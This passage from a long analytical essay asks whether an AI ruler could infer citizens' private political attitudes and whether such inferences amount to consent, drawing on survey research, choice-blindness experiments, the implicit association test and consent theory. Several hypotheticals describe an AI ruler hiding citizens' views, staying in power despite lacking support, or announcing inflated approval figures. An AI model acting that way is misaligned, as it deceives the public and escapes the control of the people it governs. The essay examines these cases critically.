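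The signals would also have to be hard to control for different reasons. If sleep, tone of voice and walking pace all reflect anxiety, all three will miss a calm opponent and wrongly flag an anxious supporter.

People may have powerful AI too. No human could manage 50 habits at once, but an AI assistant that chose what an opponent of the ruler read, planned her route and answered her messages could make her data look like a supporter's. Her advantage over the ruler would depend on whether her assistant could identify which signals the ruler's AI used. If both systems were equally capable, the ruler would still have more data, and her assistant couldn't control how she ate, slept or talked to her family.

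The AI could instead give people less reason to manage their signals. Goodhart's law applies because people gain or lose by what their signals show. If the AI used the signals only to estimate national support, and no one was ever rewarded or punished for her own reading habits, most people would have little to gain by changing those habits, provided they believed that the AI worked this way. Organised groups would still have a motive to interfere, because a campaign that persuaded a few million people to appear unhappy could shift the national figure.

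## Is there a settled private attitude to find?

If an AI ruler convinced people that their answers could neither help nor hurt them, they would have little reason to pretend, but they might still have no definite opinion to give. A private preference is what someone would express without social or political pressure, and many people have never been in that situation. A woman born under the AI's rule, for example, may never have talked about that rule unobserved.

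A claim about what she would say can still be true. A sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever drops it into tea, because of what it is made of. If she has disliked the AI for years and kept quiet, her dislike already settles what she would say if it were safe. If she has never given the matter much thought, her answer may depend on whether a stranger asks her, a friend asks her or she votes after a month of campaigning, even though she could be free of pressure in all three cases.

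It also matters when we suppose the pressure ended. If it ended this morning, she would answer as someone who grew up with the AI's schools and news. If it had never existed, she would have led a different life, and there may be no fact about what she would have thought. The definition is easier to apply if it means the woman as she is now.

### Opinions built from whatever comes to mind

Surveys give some reason to doubt that people have ready-made opinions. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Only about half gave the same answer both times on relations with Russia or on government services, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance.

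Few of them changed sides, though. On Russia, 13 per cent switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line, and on services, 10 per cent switched between wanting to cut them and wanting to keep them. About twice as many would have switched if the January and June answers had been unrelated. Most of the others who changed their answers moved to or from a middle answer or "unsure".

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on political survey questions and pick an answer to be polite. Other researchers replied that people have stable "true attitudes", which vague survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman reject both explanations. They argue that most people have reasons, or *considerations*, for favouring each side of an issue, and answer according to the ones they happen to remember.

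Suppose a woman has ten considerations about her ruler, six favourable and four unfavourable. When someone asks whether she supports him, she remembers three at random and goes with the majority. She will say yes two-thirds of the time. If she is asked twice, she will give different answers 44 per cent of the time, even though she has not lied or changed her mind.

If an earlier question reminds her of the ruler's hospitals, one of the three considerations is certain to be favourable, and her chance of saying yes rises to 83 per cent. If it reminds her of his cameras, the chance falls to 42 per cent. A real experiment during the Cold War found an effect of about this size. When Americans were asked whether communist reporters should be allowed into the United States, 37 per cent said yes. The figure was 73 per cent when the interviewer had first asked whether American reporters should be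 allowed into Russia.

An AI that knew all ten considerations could predict her answer to each version of the question. But it could not identify any one of those answers as her private preference, because nothing about her makes one more real than the others.

People can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

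The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment, hoping to discredit it, and got the same reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people chose repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent, but people seldom get that kind of practice in choosing a political leader.

Slovic's explanation is partly that choosing draws attention to whatever matters most, while setting a price or filling in a number makes people weigh one thing against another. In one study, 67 per cent of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. When other people had to fill in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. Similarly, many citizens might choose self-government over a richer life under an AI, but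 might also name a modest sum that would make up for losing it.

### Defending answers they never gave

In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether she notices. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one conducted during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants said which coalition they intended to vote for and gave their views on 12 campaign issues, such as petrol tax. While 113 of them answered, the experimenter filled in a copy of the survey with answers that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original answers by sleight of hand.

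The experimenter then asked participants to explain some of the answers. They corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, and often argued knowledgeably for the opposite of what they had first said. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92 per cent of participants accepted a total that put them on the other side.

Hall and colleagues report that 48 per cent of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, while polls put the share of undecided voters at about 10 per cent. But the 48 per cent includes 12 per cent who were undecided throughout and 6 per cent who started undecided and then picked a side. Only 29 per cent gave up a coalition they had supported. About a third of these switched to the other side, and the rest became undecided.

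The effect on votes did not appear in Argentina. For *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues used trained magicians to repeat the experiment in Buenos Aires a week before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants missed 60 per cent of the alterations, but nobody who had intended to vote for one candidate switched to the other. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, participants missed 55 per cent of the alterations. Afterwards, 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

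Some of the Argentine participants said their feelings about the other party were too strong, or that the questions had missed what they cared about. They may have been right, since someone can have vague views on energy subsidies and still be quite certain who they want as president.

People seem to notice even less when they have no stake in the subject. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers, and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 per cent of the swaps. AI companies train chatbots on judgements like these, so some of what the chatbots learn as human preferences may depend on how the question was presented.

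People who miss an alteration may still have had an opinion. They may trust the form in front of them more than their memory, or assume they misread the question. But the alteration can also change what they think. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 140 people in which opinions moved towards the false answers and were still shifted a week later. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give reasons for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the result.

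This is a problem for an AI that tells people what it has inferred about them. If it tells a citizen that her data show she supports its rule, and asks her why, she may think of reasons and come to believe them. Her later agreement would be poor evidence that the inference was right.

### Wanting what is available

Even a stable preference may be a product of the ruler's power. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously scaling down their wishes to fit what they can get. The fox isn't falsifying his preference, because he would say the same to his closest friend.

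The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting deprivation often learn to expect little, so their satisfaction is a bad measure of how well they are doing. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows, although the widows were probably no healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes an Indian woman who was paid less than men for carrying bricks and apparently did not feel wronged. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction alone cannot show whether a society is just.

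Under an AI ruler, a citizen who has never been able to vote may therefore have no wish to. If the AI inferred her attitude accurately, it would conclude that she is content, and better sensors would not change that conclusion.

But adapting to circumstances isn't always a defect. Slovic quotes the Talmud's description of a rich person as "One who is content with his portion". Elster distinguishes deliberate changes of this kind, where someone decides to want less and can explain why, from changes that happen without her knowing. Someone who gives up at 40 on becoming a concert pianist has adapted, and few people would say that her real preference is still to be one.

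We can partly test whether people reject an option because they can't have it by offering it to them. If the fox eats the grapes when somebody brings a ladder, he scorned them because they were out of reach. Similarly, a ruler could let one region elect its own government for ten years and then see whether people there wanted to return to the old system. But if they preferred elections by then, they might just have become used to them.

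### When nobody makes the criticism any more

Kuran argues that preference falsification can itself change private preferences. People can examine only a few political questions for themselves, so they rely on what they hear about the rest. When dissenters hide their views, they also withhold the facts and arguments behind them, which leaves others with less information for forming their own views. In *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993), Kuran distinguishes ideas that people have but are afraid to admit from ideas that no longer occur to them, and the first kind can become the second over time.

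Suppose 60 per cent of a population privately oppose their ruler and nobody says so in public. Suppose also that opposition survives only where parents explain it at home, and that a third of the opponents in each generation pass it on. Private opposition would fall to 20 per cent in their children's generation and about 7 per cent in their grandchildren's, while public support would stay at 100 per cent.

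In the earlier magazine example, the AI's estimate of opposition fell because opponents had learned to hide. Here opposition itself would have fallen, so an AI that reported 7 per cent would be correct. A historian might still object that the ruler had never won the argument, because people had stopped hearing the other side.

How quickly this happens is uncertain. Kuran thinks it helps to explain why the Indian caste system lasted so long. But he also says that many East Europeans still privately disliked communism after four decades of praising it. They could hear other views from churches, older relatives and foreign radio, and they could see that the West was richer. An AI that governed every country and answered most people's questions might leave people with less exposure to other views and ways of life, even if it censored nothing.

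### Can reaction times reveal the real attitude?

Some psychologists have tried to measure attitudes without relying on what people say, using the *implicit association test* (IAT). A person presses one of two keys as words and pictures appear on a screen. In one round, she presses the same key for the ruler and for pleasant words. In another, she presses the same key for the ruler and for unpleasant words. If she is faster in the first round, the psychologists score her as having a positive implicit attitude towards him.

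The usual scoring method, which Anthony Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji published in 2003, is in essence

D = (average time with unpleasant words − average time with pleasant words) ÷ standard deviation of all her times

If she averages 870 milliseconds when the ruler shares a key with unpleasant words and 750 when he shares one with pleasant words, the difference is 120 milliseconds. Dividing that by her own standard deviation, 300, gives a score of 0.4. The division keeps people from getting extreme scores just because they are slow or erratic.

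Truex and Tavana, in *Implicit Attitudes toward an Authoritarian Regime* (2019), adapted the test to measure Egyptians' attitudes to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. Roughly 58 per cent of participants had positive implicit attitudes. In a working-paper version, Truex and Tavana took this as a sign that Egyptians had more positive associations with Sisi than observers usually assumed. Government employees and Coptic Christians were more likely than others to praise him openly while having neutral or negative implicit attitudes. Implicit and explicit attitudes were also less closely correlated than in similar studies of democratic leaders, and Truex and Tavana conclude that some people were managing how they appeared.

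That is plausible, but the mismatch could have another explanation. *In Government We Trust*, a study of implicit trust in China, describes implicit attitudes as responses that people are "unwilling or unable to report". Only people who are unwilling to report a response could be falsifying. A Coptic Christian might feel uneasy when she sees Sisi and still sincerely support him, because she thinks his fall would put her community in danger. Her statement would then be a better guide to her political preference than her reaction time.

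An automatic reaction can also come from repetition. Someone who has seen the ruler's portrait beside flags and smiling children all her life may link him with pleasant words and still want him gone. Observers may value this reaction because it is hard to fake, but that doesn't make it more truly her attitude than her wish to see him gone. Similarly, a nervous flyer may board a plane because she believes it is safe, and her fear doesn't show that she secretly thinks otherwise.

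Implicit scores also predict behaviour only weakly. Greenwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.27 in a 2009 meta-analysis covering many topics. Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 in a 2013 analysis limited to race and ethnicity, and Benedek Kurdi and colleagues found one of about 0.10 in a 2019 analysis of behaviour towards social groups. If scores and behaviour followed bell curves, correlations of this size would mean that, of two people, the one with the higher score would also rank higher on the behaviour between 53 and 59 per cent of the time.

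In the 2009 analysis, implicit scores predicted racial behaviour better than people's own statements did, which gives a ruler some reason to think the test could reveal hidden attitudes. On politics, though, statements were the better predictor, mostly in countries where people could speak freely. To show that the test reveals hidden opposition to a dictator, researchers would need to compare scores with votes that people believed were secret.

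### Attitudes that last

People can still have real political attitudes. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study that followed Americans for almost four decades and found that party affiliation remained stable. Zaller later accepted that the theory in his 1992 book leaves out some "harder-to-shape attitudes". The model of considerations he developed with Feldman can describe such attitudes too. If nine of the woman's ten considerations had been unfavourable to the ruler, any three that came to mind would have led her to oppose him.

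Many falsifiers also know that they are pretending. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* (2025) quotes researchers who confidentially interviewed 1,452 students at two American universities and reported that 88 per cent had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did. The figure relies on self-reports and counts anyone who pretended even once. But a student who remembers pretending must have held an opinion different from the one she expressed.

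The best evidence comes from changes in voting rules. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, right-wing parties did much better in areas where landowners had a lot of power over their workers. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) found that this difference disappeared after the reform. Secrecy would hardly have had this effect if the workers had been voting at random. They probably already preferred other parties and had been voting as the landowners wished.

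### Which questions about a ruler have an answer?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists four signs of a genuine preference. Such a preference stays much the same over time, holds up when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with her related attitudes. The paper proposes these as checks on the human judgements used to train AI, but an AI ruler could apply them to citizens' answers about it. A practised liar might pass most of the checks in public, so they are useful only where people can speak safely. A citizen whose wishes have adapted to the AI's rule could pass all four.

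By these standards, someone who has lost a brother to a ruler's prisons probably has a definite private view on whether she would vote to remove that ruler tomorrow. People are also likely to have definite views on things they deal with every day, such as whether they fear the police. They are less likely to have definite views on whether an AI's rule is legitimate, or whether they would prefer an elected government if they have never lived under one.

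On questions like these, the same person can have several honest answers. Asked today, in complete safety, a citizen might say she is happy with the AI. If she learned that it had concealed a serious mistake, she might want it gone. After a month of talking with friends, she might decide to keep it if it published its records. The definition of a private preference best fits the first, *immediate* answer, because the definition removes only the pressure on her. The second, *informed* answer and the third, *reflective* one also require her to learn something or think further, and could differ depending on which facts she heard and whom she talked to. Whether a ruler may act on such answers before she has given them is a question about consent.

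An AI could predict what people would say if they were informed. To test the prediction, it could open its records to a random sample of citizens, let critics present those records, and hold a secret ballot that somebody else counted. Until it did, it would have no ground truth to compare its prediction with.

This kind of uncertainty can determine whether a ruler has a majority. Suppose 35 per cent of citizens firmly support the AI, 40 per cent firmly oppose it, and the other 25 per cent have six considerations in its favour and four against. With no reminder, 52 per cent of the population would say they support it. That would rise to 56 per cent if the question followed one about hospitals, and fall to 45 per cent if it followed one about cameras. The firm shares would be the same each time, so an AI could accurately report those and say that the remaining quarter had no settled view.

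## Would inferred support count as consent?

Even if every citizen had a settled private view of an AI ruler, the AI could read those views without error, and 80 per cent of citizens approved of its rule, it would still be unclear whether anyone had consented. Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong the person who consents, and approval alone doesn't usually give that permission. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, calls the power to give it "remarkably magical", because people can remove a moral barrier with a nod.

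Governments tax people, give them orders and lock some of them up. If a government needs people's consent to do these things, it matters whether the government could get that consent by inferring what they privately think.

### Is consent a decision or an act?

On the *mental-state view*, consent takes place entirely in the mind. Hurd holds that consenting to an act means intending that the other person do it, while Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that it means waiving one's objection to it. On either account, words are only evidence of consent.

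On the *behavioural view*, people must also express their decision. According to Taylor's (2013) review of *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, the book's author, the philosopher David Owens, holds that people control what counts as wronging them by making declarations. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, argues that consent requires behaviour that others can observe, and full communication when the stakes are high. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, agree with Dougherty that nobody can make a promise without telling the other person, but deny that consent also requires communication.

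Bolinger (2019) argues in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* that communicating consent is enough, whatever the speaker privately thinks, because people must be able to tell whether they have permission. The table applies these views to three citizens who have nothing to fear from the ruler.

| What consent requires | Likes the AI's rule but has never been asked | Has silently decided to permit it | Says yes but inwardly refuses |
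|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | No | Yes | No |
| A decision and its expression | No | No | No |
| Communication alone | No | No | Yes |

The first citizen hasn't consented under any of these views, except perhaps Hurd's, if her liking for the AI amounts to an intention that it should govern. Renzo (2022) explains why in *Defective Normative Powers* by imagining a device that reads people's desires perfectly. Even if the device shows that you want me to use your car, I have to wait for you to decide whether to let me, because people can want something and still refuse to permit it.

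Renzo then imagines a device that lights up when you waive your right to have me leave your car alone. He sees no reason for me to wait until you speak as well, since the permission comes from your decision and speech only reports it. So on a serious theory of consent, a mind-reading ruler could obtain consent in silence if it could detect that decision. But the methods in earlier sections are meant to infer attitudes, and a citizen can have an attitude to the AI for years without deciding to permit anything.

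Even a very accurate prediction of a citizen's decision might not count as her consent. Gerver (2020) argues in *Inferring Consent Without Communication* that both sides must know that consent exists and know that the other knows, but that they can sometimes infer this without communicating. In one of her cases, a hurricane threatens the porch of a man who is abroad and can't get a message to his neighbour Katya. She infers that he would let her onto his property to reinforce it, and that he expects her to infer this. Renzo objects that she would have drawn the same conclusion if he had decided, on a whim, to keep everyone out. She may be right to save the porch, but she is responding to what people normally want rather than to his decision. An AI that infers a citizen's support from her age and tastes is likewise responding to what people like her normally support rather than to her own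 decision.

Dougherty gives a reason to doubt that a decision is binding even if an AI can detect it. In his example, Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party and decides that it isn't worth collecting, but later changes her mind and asks for it back. He argues that the scarf is still hers because she never told anyone she was giving it up. People value being able to reconsider before they commit, and an AI that treated their decisions as final as soon as they made them would take that away. The problem is more serious if one moment's decision gives the AI ten years in power than if citizens can withdraw their consent as easily as they gave it.

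Renzo also distinguishes full consent, in which one person's decision guides what the other does, from *defective* consent. He imagines watching through a security camera as his estranged son prepares to take money from his car. He silently decides to permit it so that his son won't be a thief. The son then has permission, but he would have taken the money anyway, so he may still owe his father an apology or an explanation.

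Citizens who reconcile themselves to a ruler they can't remove are like the father. Even if an AI correctly read a waiver in every citizen's mind, their consent would be defective unless the AI would have given up power if they had refused. It could hardly stop governing one dissenter while still governing her neighbors, so in practice it could respond only if a large part of the population refused.

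Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, suggests that consent also requires both parties to be able to observe the act of consent and to know that they both can. He leaves open whether futuristic brain scanners could meet this condition without anyone communicating, but a secret scan clearly couldn't. But his argument is about friends and sexual partners, and he accepts that shared understanding may matter less in business dealings between strangers. It is unclear which of these relationships is more like the one between a government and its citizens.

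### Cancelling a false yes and supplying a missing one

Suppose 900 of 1,000 citizens sign a pledge accepting the AI's rule and 100 decline. The AI finds that 200 of the signatories inwardly refuse, and that 40 of those who declined privately approve. It should count 700 people as consenting. It has good reason to remove the 200, but much less reason to add the 40, who had the chance to say yes and didn't.

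The asymmetry arises because consent has several requirements. Someone who consents must decide to, perhaps express the decision, know enough about what she is agreeing to, and be free to refuse. Inference can therefore rule out valid consent by showing that one requirement is missing, but it can't establish consent by showing that just one is met. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022), a paper on consent in AI research, requires among other things that the person who receives consent has neither subjugated nor misled the person who gives it. The consent of many of the remaining 700 might fail that test if they signed because the AI controls their jobs.

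Bolinger's view seems to be an exception, because it allows an insincere yes to be valid. She argues that people can't read one another's minds, so they would risk wronging someone by accident if only a sincere yes counted. Renzo similarly argues that if I deliberately make you believe that you may take my car, I lose my right to complain when you do. Both arguments protect people who can't know about the hidden refusal. An AI that can read the refusal doesn't need that protection, and it has even less claim to it if the citizen lied because she was afraid of the AI.

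Overruling a yes is also dangerous. A woman who freely says she supports the AI could reasonably resent being told that she doesn't mean it. Real inference methods make mistakes, and a ruler could use alleged insincerity as an excuse to ignore people's answers. If the AI suspects that a yes is insincere, it would do better to ask again under safer conditions than to record a no.

Inferred attitudes can also affect how serious a wrong is. Dougherty argues that acting without someone's expressed consent can be impermissible even if she is willing, but that acting against her will is much worse. He is writing about sex, but the point seems to apply to government too. An AI that rules people who don't mind but never agreed wrongs them less than one that rules people who want it gone.

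### Does staying count as agreeing?

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that legitimate government rests on consent. Since few people had ever expressly agreed to be governed, he added that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even by travelling freely on the highway, gives *tacit consent* to obey its laws while there.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages can't freely choose to leave his country. He compared saying that the peasant consents by staying to saying that a man on a ship consents to the captain's authority, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. If an AI governed the whole world, people would have no other country to move to.

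Perfect inference would partly change Hume's example. It could show that the man likes the captain and would stay even if the ship were in port. But the evidence for this would be his attitude rather than his staying aboard, which he would have done whatever he thought.

The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can express consent in the right conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he describes a chairman who announces a new time for a board meeting and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have agreed. They know the chairman will treat silence as agreement, they have time to object, and they can do so easily and without suffering for it. A citizen whose attitudes an AI infers without her knowledge doesn't know there is anything to agree or object to.

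An AI could try to meet Simmons's conditions openly. It could announce that on a certain day it would read each citizen's thoughts to learn whether they permitted its rule, and that a silent "no" would count as a refusal. Objecting would then take no effort, and neighbours couldn't overhear. This is probably the best case for inferred consent, because people would in effect be voting by thought, knowing that their decisions had consequences. They would have to trust the AI to count a refusal and not punish it.

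### Would they have agreed?

A ruler might instead claim that people would have agreed if it had asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, criticising a similar argument in the 1970s, wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, not knowing its worth, and learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody could force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, even if an AI correctly infers that a citizen would have agreed to its rule last year, that does not show that she owes it anything now.

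If well-informed people from every part of society would accept the AI's rule, that is still evidence that the arrangement is fair. But Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), distinguishes whether a state is worth having from whether it has a right to govern a particular person. A broadband company may offer an excellent service at a fair price and still have no right to bill a household that never signed up. He also objects to theories that base a state's legitimacy on its subjects' attitudes, because a state could then make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating them.

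In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that one person can have authority over another without actual agreement. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help her with the injured after a plane crash, and he refuses. Estlund argues that the passenger is wrong to refuse to put himself under her direction, so his refusal is void and she has authority over him as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*. An AI might likewise claim that its rule prevents disasters and that citizens would be wrong to refuse it.

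Inferring people's attitudes would add nothing to that claim, because normative consent depends on what people ought to accept. If the argument worked, it would apply even to citizens who hated the AI. Showing that refusal is wrong is also much harder when the authority is permanent and covers all of life. The passenger has seconds to decide and a narrow task to do, whereas citizens have time to consider other ways of preventing disasters. Estlund himself replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He denies that knowing best gives someone the right to rule.

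### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors already have to act on inferred wishes when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. Most people leave no instructions, so relatives often have to make the decision the patient would have made, which is called a *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better prediction helps only with the factual question.

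A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly only about 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how researchers would survey many people about treatments they might want, then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what a similar patient would choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) sets out a common objection, that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values and not correlations among people of the same race or age.

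*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tried to meet this objection by proposing a language model trained on the individual's own data. Critics say the model might be inaccurate, expose private messages or damage family relationships. Some also doubt that it would understand a patient's reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants can help even if nobody knows why. They add that a model could cite evidence for people to judge, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live if he couldn't communicate.

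Another research group has since built a prototype using different machine-learning methods. Its mean accuracy was up to 70.6 per cent, which is about as good as relatives. But nobody can fully check such predictions, because the patient can't confirm them, and even a patient who recovers may no longer think as she did before.

Gligorov and Randall, whom Earp and colleagues quote, raise preference falsification as an objection, warning that people's public statements may reflect "fear of reprimand and judgment". Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that patients may also try to make a good impression when they discuss future treatment with doctors or family. They suggest using interviews and medical records alongside or instead of social media.

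Even if the AI ruler could infer attitudes perfectly, the analogy to patients fails because citizens can be asked. Earp and colleagues offer their predictor for patients who have lost the capacity to decide, and doctors are supposed to ask adults who still have it. A surgeon who relied on a flawless predictor and operated on a conscious patient without asking would still wrong her, even if she would have said yes.

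Doctors also can't avoid a choice, since withholding treatment is a choice too, and the patient may die before anyone can consult her. An AI seeking permission to govern can usually wait for an answer. It also benefits if the answer is yes, so it is less like a worried daughter than a drug company predicting which patients would want its product. And patients can agree in advance to the use of a predictor and choose which data it may use. Earp and colleagues want this where possible, and they expect relatives and doctors to weigh the prediction alongside other evidence.

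*Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) describes something closer to the citizens' case. Researchers who use people's data may have to ask permission repeatedly, which becomes a burden. Hutton and Henderson collected people's decisions about sharing data and tested whether a system could predict the rest. It seemed to work for people whose choices followed the usual pattern, and the system would keep asking everyone else. In politics, such a system would often fail to ask people it should ask, because a careful falsifier looks like everyone else and the AI would assume that she agreed.

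Two of the critics, Ballantyne and Style, made a better suggestion, that a predictor could draft someone's medical instructions for her to correct and approve while she still could. An AI could similarly draft a citizen's answers to a long constitutional questionnaire. Her approval would be her own act, though the choice-blindness experiments suggest that many people would sign drafts containing answers they had never given.

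### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for acting on inferred wishes is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. He suggested giving an extremely powerful AI the goal of working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

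In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help will see that box A won't give Fred what he wants. A ruler that followed only what people currently say, or even think, would give him box A, which is empty.

The proposal has advantages over counting attitudes. It allows for people's mistakes, and it doesn't lock in the moral opinions of the programmers or of one generation. It may also deal better with adapted preferences, because a citizen who has never imagined voting may want to vote once she knows more, and the AI would take account of that.

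Yudkowsky presents it as a goal for an AI, though, not as a way to get anyone's permission. If somebody did present it as consent, Dworkin's objection would apply with even more force. The owner in his example, as he was on Monday, would at least have agreed to sell. Here the person who agrees is an idealised version of a citizen. That version may never exist, and the real citizen might refuse. Suppose someone tells Fred where the diamond is and he still insists on box A. A friend could think him foolish, but most people would say the friend has to give him box A.

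The proposal partly answers this, because people's wishes also govern how the AI extrapolates and interprets those wishes. If people would, on reflection, want a ruler to ask them before acting on their behalf, an AI that extrapolated correctly would ask. Yudkowsky also discussed letting one person see the outcome in advance and veto it. This would let an actual human being refuse, though it would not amount to everyone's consent. He later described the whole scheme as too complicated for the first advanced AI anyone tries to build.

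### What if only the ruler knows?

So far only the AI has learned what citizens think. An experiment in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), suggests how much it can matter that citizens don't know one another's views. By custom, Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. The researchers brought 500 young married men in Riyadh together in groups and privately asked each of them whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 87 per cent said yes, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of their group had.

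The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who hadn't.

| Three to five months later, the wife had | Husband not told | Husband told |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
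| Had an interview | 1% | 6% |

The number of wives who had such jobs did not clearly increase. The later figures also come from the men's own reports, and some men may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Still, the information changed what men did without anyone trying to persuade them that women should work.

If an AI ruler had inferred these men's attitudes and kept the result to itself, each man would have gone on believing that he was unusual, even if the estimate had been perfect. An AI ruler that hid what people thought of it would also have the advantage mentioned earlier over opponents who can't tell how many they are. A well-meaning AI that knew it lacked support and stayed in power to "prepare for a transition" would be relying on its opponents not knowing how many others agreed with them.

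The Saudi men could act at home once they knew the figure. Before joining a protest, each person also wants to know that the others know the figure and expect her to come. A private message to every citizen might not create this *common knowledge*, but an announcement that everyone hears together would.

Publication could also bring a ruler down by setting off the kind of cascade Kuran describes. Suppose the AI announces that a fifth of citizens want it gone, and people take this as a forecast of how many will oppose it openly. That would start a bandwagon in the imaginary society D from the first section, but not in society B. So the same figure, honestly reported, might topple one government and leave another untouched, and some who joined the bandwagon would have wanted only moderate change. An AI might cite this risk as a reason for secrecy, but it could do so whether or not it was popular.

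### Can citizens check the result?

Even if an AI publishes its estimate of a ruler's support, citizens have little reason to believe it. A ruler with 80 per cent support would like to announce 80 per cent, and so would a ruler with 30. If both do, citizens can't tell from the announcement which ruler they have. In October 2002, Iraqi officials announced that all 11,445,638 eligible voters had taken part in a referendum and that every one had backed Saddam Hussein. Readers could at least see that this figure was absurd, whereas an AI could announce a believable one, such as 71 per cent.

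The AI could let each citizen privately see what it had recorded about her. Suppose it claims 80 per cent support when the true figure is 40, and all its errors are in its own favour. Half of the people it lists as supporters would find a false entry. But each would see only her own entry and could take it for a rare mistake. To discover the pattern, they would have to tell one another that they opposed the ruler, which is what they were afraid to do.

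Outside auditors could repeat the analysis, but they would need everyone's private data and a trustworthy set of known answers. Most citizens couldn't follow the analysis, so they would have to trust the auditors instead of the AI.

A secret ballot is easier to check than inferred support. Representatives of rival parties can watch officials seal the boxes and count the papers, without needing a theory of how minds work. In October 1988, Augusto Pinochet asked Chileans to give him eight more years in power, and about 56 per cent voted no. The opposition had organised its own count from polling stations around the country, and the head of the air force publicly acknowledged the result that night, so Pinochet would have found it hard to announce a different one.

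A ballot also lets people do things that an attitude reading doesn't. A voter decides when to settle her opinion and can change it until she marks the paper. She can refuse to answer by staying at home or leaving the paper blank, and nobody needs to know her reasons or her other opinions. When officials publish the count, citizens learn how many others agree with them without learning how any individual voted. If the result is binding, voters can remove the ruler themselves instead of waiting for the ruler to decide that the inferred disapproval is high enough.

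Voters may still not trust a ballot's secrecy if an AI can infer their votes from everything else they do. A ballot is therefore most useful if the AI can't link ballot papers to voters, and if someone other than the AI controls the count and can enforce the result.

Winning a ballot doesn't give a ruler everyone's consent either. If 80 per cent vote to keep the AI, the other 20 per cent have said no, and some of the 80 per cent may only have thought the alternative was worse. Defenders of democracy usually justify ruling the minority by saying that everyone had an equal vote and can try again at the next election. An AI that relied on inferred support could not offer its opponents an equal vote or another election.

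## Is reading attitudes a form of surveillance, and can it be limited?

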